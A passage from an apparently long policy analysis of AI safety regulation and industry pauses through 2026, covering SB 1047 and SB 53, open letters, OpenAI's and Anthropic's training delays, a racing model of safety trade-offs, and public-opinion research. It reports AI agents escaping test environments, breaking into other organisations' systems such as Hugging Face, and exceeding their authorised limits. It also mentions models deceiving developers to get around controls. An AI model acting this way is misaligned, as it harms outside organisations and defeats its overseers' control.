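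A panel of four experts answered in November with proposals for compulsory independent testing, incident reports within 48 hours and whistleblower protection for contractors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel went beyond SB 1047 by proposing that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown themselves. Its proposals would also let them cap the use of AI to design its own successors, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. These are recommendations, and Newsom will leave office before the legislature can do much with them. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

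### What the veto changed

The length of the delay varies by provision. SB 1047 would normally have taken effect in January 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so published safety plans became compulsory about a year later than they might have. That year probably made little difference to the plans, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53.

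SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, but at the end of that year no California law required them. If the legislature passes the panel's proposals in 2027, compulsory audits might begin in 2028, two years later than under SB 1047. Nothing has replaced the bill's broad duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model.

The break-outs of 2026 show the effect of SB 53's weaker reporting rule. The law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company does not have to report a break-in to the state if it hurts nobody and involves no such deception. SB 1047 would have given the company 72 hours to report a model that acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Some of the 2026 incidents probably met that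 test, though lawyers could have disputed whether the increase in risk was demonstrable. A report would not have prevented the first break-in, but it might have led officials to act before a later one.

The veto probably had little effect on how fast AI developed or which companies led. SB 1047 did not limit the size of models, and it would have held up a release only if a developer found, or should have found, an unreasonable risk. Its main effect would have been on safety work, especially at companies that did less of it voluntarily. Even the benefit to safety was uncertain because companies might have challenged the law in court, and a stricter law would have been a more tempting target for President Trump, who issued an order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI.

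Counting other states makes the veto's influence larger but harder to measure. Brice notes that SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard, and SB 53 seems to have done so instead. In December 2025, as New York's governor was about to sign the RAISE Act, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) described California's regulation as "effectively" becoming law in New York too. If New York followed California's text, Newsom's veto weakened the rules in a state he did not govern. The evidence for Illinois is thinner. CalMatters describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's law, but two legislatures facing the same companies and lobbyists can reach similar compromises without copying. It is also unclear whether either state would have adopted a law as strict as SB 1047. If that had been the only model, some legislators might have preferred to pass nothing.

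### Whether another governor would have signed

Newsom's record is the best evidence that circumstances mattered as much as character. He rejected compulsory audits in 2024, accepted disclosure in 2025 and asked for audits and a kill switch in 2026. Over that period, AI became more capable, more companies accepted outside evaluation, and AI agents attacked real targets. He was a likely presidential candidate throughout, so ambition alone can't explain the change, though it may have given him a reason to support stricter rules once the public was alarmed.

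Any other Democratic governor in 2024 would have faced the same companies, the same members of Congress and the same fear of losing jobs and tax revenue. Some would still have signed, given the large majorities in the legislature and the favourable poll. Wiener seems to have thought the person in office mattered. In February 2026 he predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But Newsom himself took up audits again seven months later, after the break-outs.

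A reasonable guess is that a different governor had about a one-in-three chance of signing SB 1047 as written, and a better chance of signing a negotiated version. Wiener said after the veto that it would have been helpful to hear the governor's views beforehand, which suggests that Newsom had not tried to negotiate the text. A governor who negotiated might have signed something like SB 53 a year earlier, perhaps with SB 1047's audits still in it.

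### Wiener and the groups behind him

Wiener's influence is easier to see in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, than in SB 53, which passed. Without SB 1047, Newsom might not have convened the experts whose report helped SB 53 pass. TIME calls SB 1047 the first bill of its kind, so no other legislator had an obvious alternative that would have reached Newsom that year. Another legislator would probably have proposed something after the 2026 incidents frightened the public. If so, Wiener brought forward rules on catastrophic risk by about a year in California, and perhaps by longer in states that followed.

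Wiener shares the credit with the sponsors, though it is hard to say how much each deserves. Encode and Economic Security California Action supported both bills, which gave the campaign continuity after the veto, but other groups joined or left without ending it. None of the groups could introduce a bill, and Wiener might have struggled to draft one on such a technical subject without specialist help.

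By 2026 Wiener was easier to replace, since McNerney and Bauer-Kahan wrote that year's audit laws and a different organisation, Fathom, sponsored SB 813. When Newsom issued his September order, Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was still guiding policy. He had an interest in saying so, but the return of audits and the kill switch supports his claim. In November, voters elected him to Pelosi's seat in Congress, and he has promised to introduce an AI safety bill there.

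## Advocates and employees: from the 2023 pause letter to the delays of 2026

Unlike Scott Wiener, who could introduce a bill, advocates outside government and most employees of AI companies can only argue, publish or resign, and must rely on others to act. The first large campaign to slow AI began in March 2023, and for more than three years no leading company halted training in response. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic postponed training its next model. The advocates may have finally succeeded, but there are other possible explanations. AI agents had begun breaking into other organisations' computers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

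### Three appeals

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak of Apple, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Slowing AI down had been an unpopular idea even among people who feared AI, as the researcher Katja Grace had complained in an essay a few months earlier.

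No leading company paused. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk started xAI the same year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was probably describing the company's existing schedule, since he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

The next appeal asked for much less and attracted more powerful signatories. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. The statement was easy for the three executives to sign because it committed them to nothing, but it also made the subject respectable for politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September.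 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to it publicly and announced about a week later that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. But he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before the statement, so he may already have been planning something.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. American policy moved in the opposite direction two months later, when Trump issued an order to discourage states from regulating AI.

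### August and September 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was the first to slow down. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped. Business Standard also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical.

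Employees of AI companies also published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and two researchers resigned from Anthropic. Jon Benton, who left around the start of September, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon left about a week later, warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". His warning spread widely online. By 11 September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

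The next day Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

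He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

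Anthropic committed only to the first. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported that Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and that pacing had been "a primary topic" of its discussions in recent weeks. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path.

The American and Chinese governments, whose cooperation Amodei needed, were less welcoming. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China and protect an American monopoly.

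OpenAI paused again later in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, links this pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter, credits the company's own researchers with raising the alarm. If so, they were among the most effective employees described here, and they worked inside the company, through tests that OpenAI had asked for.

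On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, and has no legal force, according to the Associated Press. Advocates of slowing down got a promise of more inspection, but Trump had just refused to limit the speed of AI development.

### The delay announced in November

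Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. It announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the time was mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He adds that no safety or security incident caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

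Some of the other measures could outlast the six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to work such as alignment and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every four months, the wait would take up about an eighth of the time between models under Anthropic's rule, and between half and three quarters under the proposed law.

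Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a reply within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

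The thresholds would rely partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because the company produces them with internal code. Amodei wants a government agency to enforce the rules, while Altman and Brockman left enforcement open. Although OpenAI's proposal goes further in principle, it is therefore less ready to be applied as a limit.

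### Steering the bus and slowing it

Amodei took the middle view in the debate over determinism in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, writing that people could not stop progress in AI but could steer it. Fourteen months later he argued for much more steering in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for compulsory testing modelled on aircraft regulation, with a government power to block dangerous models. He thought tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but advised against adopting them before the evidence supported them.

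By September he wanted to slow progress itself. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he believes it can be built safely. His position on stopping AI has not changed since 2025, but he has changed his mind about whether its developers can slow down and whether slowing down would do any good.

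Amodei defends his earlier view by asking what researchers would have done with the extra time in 2023. He says that studying that year's weak models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but a pause would also have given legislators time, and Amodei complained in his June essay that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. He argued there that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers, because nobody knew what form they would take. But some precautions, such as protecting model weights against theft (the first purpose of the 2026 delay), did not require anybody to foresee what a swarm of agents would do.

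### What caused the change

Three explanations compete, and process tracing can weaken some of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates and employees | Companies slow down after letters and resignations, and adopt the advocates' ideas | Amodei used the name of the employees' letter for his own goal | OpenAI first paused before either researcher resigned |
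| Incidents | Companies that lose control of their agents slow down soon afterwards | Both of OpenAI's pauses | Amodei denies that an incident caused Anthropic's delay |
| Legal and commercial pressure | Delays protect assets, cost little and suit investors | Anthropic wanted to prevent theft, and disclosed the delay before selling shares | It warned investors that delays could cost it revenue |

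The incidents explain OpenAI's behaviour best. The company slowed down in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September after another agent got out. The resignations cannot have caused the August pause, because they came later. The 2023 letter stopped nothing, and after Jan Leike resigned publicly in 2024, OpenAI disbanded his team. Similar acts by similar people were followed by very different events in 2026, so something else must have changed, and the attacks on real companies are the obvious candidate.

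Amodei's case is harder to judge. He wanted testing in June and a slowdown in September, so whatever persuaded him probably happened in between. The two reasons he gives, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, both fit that timing. He doesn't list the employees' letter as a reason, but he linked to it where he named his goal in the essay, so he knew of it. He had also just lost two researchers, which gave him a motive to leave them out. An early draft of the essay, or messages from the week Coxon left, might settle how much they influenced him, but neither is public.

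Other people were reaching similar conclusions more or less independently. In July Hassabis had proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that the industry must either keep its safety methods in step with progress or coordinate to slow down, and Altman raised a joint pause with his staff days later. If Amodei had written nothing, one of them would probably have called for much the same thing that autumn. They were less likely to have made his commitment to outside evaluators without him, since Altman adopted it the day he read about it and called it a great idea. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, so the companies were beginning to give outsiders access.

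Evaluators' access also shows how quickly such promises can shrink. Anthropic gave METR internal data and staff interviews, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access employees have, because both want to protect trade secrets.

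Employees may also influence AI companies through their choice of where to work. Amodei says that when recruits pick Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he names no practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, but says that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't care much about. If the strategy works as Amodei describes, a handful of sought-after researchers can change a rival's policy without resigning or signing a letter like the one from OpenAI's staff in 2023.

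### The commercial explanation

Anthropic had told investors about the delay five weeks before Amodei told the public. Its 26 October filing, a document companies must publish before listing their shares, disclosed a delay of more than a month to strengthen protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership on safety. The company listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei's second essay came 11 days later.

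The early disclosure shows that Amodei didn't invent the delay for the essay. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. One reader of StanislavKrym's post, using the name Archimedes, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay. Until an evaluator with access to the schedule reports on it, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the delay's length.

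Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to prevent theft. A stolen model would give a competitor the results of an expensive training run for free, and the company was about to ask the public for $81 billion. This motive explains the security half of the delay much better than the alignment half. Anthropic also warned in the filing that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same document that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it does not intend to pace the frontier alone. On that reading, Anthropic delayed despite commercial pressure that mostly favoured speed.

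Some critics suspect that Amodei's call for a slowdown serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The leading company has the most to gain if all of them slow together. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening officials into writing rules that suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas Amodei is arguing his case openly to a public that distrusts the industry. Amodei's proposed law would also let states set stricter rules and leave companies liable for harm they cause, which would be an odd request if he wanted to protect Anthropic. But these arguments bear more on his proposals to Congress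 than on why he delayed a training run.

The share price adds very little evidence. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the second essay, but MSCI added them to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy. The delay had also been public since October, so investors had probably allowed for it already. An event study could support, at most, the conclusion that investors did not treat the essay as a disaster.

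The incidents probably account for most of the change at OpenAI, which would very likely have paused in both August and September without any letter or resignation. At Anthropic, the incidents seem to have turned an old worry into a policy, and employees supplied some of the policy's wording and perhaps its urgency. Anthropic's delay depended heavily on who ran the company. Its founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely control it, so investors could not easily have overruled them. No other laboratory announced a comparable delay without being forced to by an incident.

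### How much six weeks is worth

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best models have been improving by about 15 points a year, or about 1.7 points every six weeks. The two leading models in September 2026 were 2 points apart, so a six-week delay could erase most of a company's lead. Amodei implied this when he called such a delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

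The delay's length is uncertain because "November to January" could mean anything from just over four weeks to three months. The table converts several possible lengths at the same rate and adds an earlier delay for comparison. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

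| Delay | Length | Points on the index | Compared with the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, as first disclosed in October | Just over 1 month | About 1.3 | Two thirds |
| Pretraining, Amodei's minimum | 6 weeks | 1.7 | Nearly all |
| Pretraining, from 1 November to 31 January | 13 weeks | 3.8 | Almost double |
| Release of Mythos | 4 months | 5 | Two and a half times |

These conversions treat Anthropic as an average company. If METR's finding of doubled speed also applied to the index, which nobody has shown, six weeks would correspond to about 3.5 points. But Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Holding back Mythos also differs from postponing a training run, because a company can use an unreleased model internally, including to build the next one. So four months without a release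 may slow the company's own research less than six weeks without pretraining.

For the world as a whole, the delay matters only while Anthropic would have had the best model. Suppose Anthropic would have taken the lead on 1 June 2027 and OpenAI would have passed it on 1 August. With a six-week delay, Anthropic takes the lead in the middle of July. For six weeks, the best model in existence is worse than it would have been, and after 1 August there is no difference. If OpenAI would have been ahead throughout, as its GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch's index in September, the delay does not change the best score.

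This is more complicated if a model helps build its successor, because Anthropic's next model would then be late too, and the lost time could carry forward. That is also why the staff transfers may matter more than the delay itself. A hundred people working on alignment and security for a year do 100 person-years of work, whoever releases the best model in the meantime. Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei said he wanted.

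### Whether rivals filled the gap

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical repost. Google claims that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Mowshowitz collected enthusiastic reactions to it, some from people who found it solved problems no other model could. OpenAI, which had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, had released Astra 6.2 by the end of November. If the newer model went to much the same customers, OpenAI's pause delayed their access to a new model by perhaps two months.

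These releases show only that Anthropic's rivals were moving quickly regardless of Amodei's essay. Companies need months to prepare a model, so none of the releases can be a response to the essay, and even the October filing came too late to explain what Google released that month. Hassabis had praised the call to slow down, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the same month that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, but Google's releases continued. OpenAI's did too, although its leaders said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

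Anthropic's product releases hardly slowed either. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. It has since held back new frontier models from general release until it is better at detecting misuse. But the model whose pretraining it postponed would not have reached customers in 2026 anyway, so any gap for rivals to fill will open in 2027, when that model is late. By then Google and OpenAI will have known about the delay for months and could plan their releases around it.

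## Whether feeling powerless reduces work on safety

Google and OpenAI kept releasing models after Amodei called for slower progress, and an outsider could easily conclude that nobody can slow AI down. Critics of determinism worry that this conclusion is self-fulfilling, because people who think they cannot affect AI will spend less time, money or political effort on safety than they would if they thought they had some influence.

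A survey showing that people who feel powerless do less would not prove that the feeling reduces their work, because the work may also affect the feeling. Someone who volunteers for a campaign, for example, may meet legislators and come to feel influential. The best evidence would come from an experiment that changed the beliefs of randomly chosen people and then counted what they did. The effect may also differ between groups. A member of the public can vote or protest, a senator can write a bill, an engineer can refuse an assignment, and a safety researcher already works on the problem full time.

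### How a belief could reduce effort

Psychologists use the term *perceived efficacy* for a person's belief that their own action, or their group's, can change an outcome. People often believe this about their group but not about themselves. For example, a voter may be sure that her party can change the law but also sure that her own vote won't decide the election. If she cares only about her own effect, she won't vote.

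Diffusion of responsibility differs from feeling powerless, because people hold back when they think somebody else will help. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording of one speaker apparently having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The students in the larger group had no reason to doubt that they could fetch help. Such people are more likely to act if they are told that nobody else is acting than if they are told that action works.

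People also justify doing something harmful by pointing to what others would probably do. An engineer may think a project is dangerous and join it anyway, because someone else would take the job if she refused. Hinton called this "the normal excuse" when he spoke about his own career.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that another scientist would otherwise do it. Glover did not think the excuse always fails, but he thought people overlook the side effects of what they do. Taking the job makes it a little more respectable, and refusing it may lead colleagues to reconsider.

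He also argued against the idea that a contribution doesn't count if it is too small to notice. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the whole village still goes hungry, but every bandit can say that he made no difference to anybody, because no villager could notice one missing bean. Glover concluded that a bandit who takes a hundredth of everyone's lunch has done as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch.

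Derek Parfit developed these arguments in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If only individual effects mattered, neither shooter would have done wrong, because neither changed the outcome. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are large. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives is worth as much, on average, as saving one life for certain.

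Parfit thought that replaceability should affect where people put their effort. In another of his examples, four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners, and five are available. If one of the five could instead save ten other people on his own, he should leave the miners to the other four. Similarly, someone who expects others to do a safety project has a good reason to choose a more neglected one, but not to do nothing.

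The excuse also leaves out the value of a delay, as it did in Hinton's case. "Someone else will do it" usually means someone else will do it later, so the person using the excuse still has to show that the delay has no value.

### A race in which safety costs speed

A mathematical version of the excuse concerns AI developers who cut precautions because their rivals might. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, on the assumption that only the first one matters. The model works as follows:

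1. There are *n* teams. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. This is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster.
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*. The highest score wins.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

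Suppose no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, and all have chosen the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. Each time this turns a loss into a win, the team gains *es* on average. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by *d*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

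*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1

If every team can see every other team's skill, a leader with a lead of *L* chooses a safety level of *s* = *L*/*e*, again up to 1, because any more would tempt the runner-up to reduce its own safety and overtake it. The table gives the resulting average probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Disaster if everybody knows every team's skill |
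|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The danger rises with more teams, with more enmity and, as *Racing to the precipice* notes with surprise, with more information.

In the model, the effect of feeling powerless depends on what a team thinks it cannot influence. Teams cut safety because they think their choices influence who wins. A team convinced that it could not affect the result would gain nothing by cutting corners, and would take every precaution in case it won. But a team that believed precautions did nothing to prevent a disaster would drop them, because they would only slow it down.

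In the model, one team that chooses more safety lowers the risk of disaster a little but greatly reduces its own chance of winning. For example, if two teams with *e* = 1 and no information each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team alone raises *s* to 1, its chance of winning falls to 12.5% and the risk falls to about 44%. If both teams raise *s* to 1, the risk disappears and each still wins half the time.

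The model's results depend on assumptions that differ from real conditions. Companies sell products before the race ends, several can succeed at once, and some safety work makes a product better. Armstrong and his colleagues also treated each team as a single decision-maker, so the model doesn't represent an employee who feels powerless inside a team.

### What the public believes

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) found that most people in Britain feel powerless over AI. In its survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the population, 61.8% of those who had heard of AI disagreed that they were able to influence how it develops. In about 30% of the explanations, respondents mentioned a lack of technical expertise, and in a similar share they said that nobody asks for ordinary people's views. Some older respondents thought they were too old to be heard. Other respondents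 thought the technology would develop whatever anyone did.

The survey came before ChatGPT, and people might answer differently now. In a later American survey, Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*, a majority said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. That is a different question, because someone who can't avoid a chatbot at the bank may still think that voters can influence the law. Neither survey measured whether people who felt powerless did less. The British respondents who felt powerless may also have been right, since one person in a country of nearly 70 million has very little influence over AI. One respondent pointed out that consumers might have some influence as a group through the products they choose, but the British survey asked only about personal influence.

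The closest thing to an experiment on this question is *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026). They first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI mainly replaces workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than people who thought it mainly creates jobs. The difference remained after controlling for respondents' politics, social background and attitudes to technology.

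They then ran two experiments with nationally representative samples, one of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and one of 1,200 in the United States. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour, and others read that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI.

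These experiments provide good evidence that a message about AI can reduce people's willingness to take part in politics, but the effect of feeling powerless remains uncertain. Neither message told participants that they had no influence. Reading about job losses might make people feel powerless, but it might also make them angry with politicians or worried about money. The University of Vienna, where two of the researchers work, says in its announcement that the researchers did not study the psychological mechanism. Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI, a sensible idea that the experiments did not test. The experiments also relied on what people said they were willing to do, and many who say they would contact a politician never do.

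*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study of American opinion, found that 37.5% of respondents expected AI to have a range of bad economic effects, such as replacing workers' skills and lowering wages. These people tended to support taxing and regulating AI and slowing its adoption, even though the same belief reduced engagement in the European study. Both findings can be true, since a person can want a law and still see no point in campaigning for it.

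### Wanting action and taking it

More Americans want AI regulated than a year ago, even though many feel they have little control over it. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults at about the same time, found that 65% thought so. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of people who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If feeling powerless reduces the public's work on safety, it apparently does so by stopping people from acting on their opinions rather than by changing what they think.

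Alarming news can even increase support for drastic measures. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found in experiments that people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted companies to develop it safely were less likely to. The first result fits the idea that people ask for action when they expect it to work. The second looks more like diffusion of responsibility, with people leaving safety to the companies. Both are correlations, and favouring regulation may itself lead people to trust governments more.

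Decades of research on other causes suggests that people who believe their group can succeed are more likely to act. A 2008 meta-analysis by Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined earlier studies of protest and other collective action. It found a correlation of about 0.34 between this belief and people's willingness to act or actual participation. In a typical population, a correlation of that size means that about 61% of people with above-average belief in their group are also above average in action, compared with 39% of the rest. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren, covering 403 samples and about 124,000 people, also found this link.

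A correlation of 0.34 is respectable in psychology, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people. A sense of injustice and a sense of belonging to the group predicted action about as well. Many of the studies measured intentions only once, so they cannot show that the belief came first. Feeling powerless also does not always make people passive. In studies of German students and of Muslims in India and Britain, published in 2011, Nicole Tausch and her colleagues found that belief in a group's efficacy predicted peaceful protest but not support for violence. Support for violence was sometimes greater among people with less hope of success.

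Some explanations for public inaction don't involve feeling powerless. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of human extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate rapid growth and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least. In their separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

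Trippenbach and two of his three co-authors work for organisations that run campaigns, so they have a professional interest in concluding that better messages would help. If most people rank AI below half a dozen other problems, a campaign to convince them that they have influence may achieve little, because those it convinced would probably act on a problem they care about more.

### Senators

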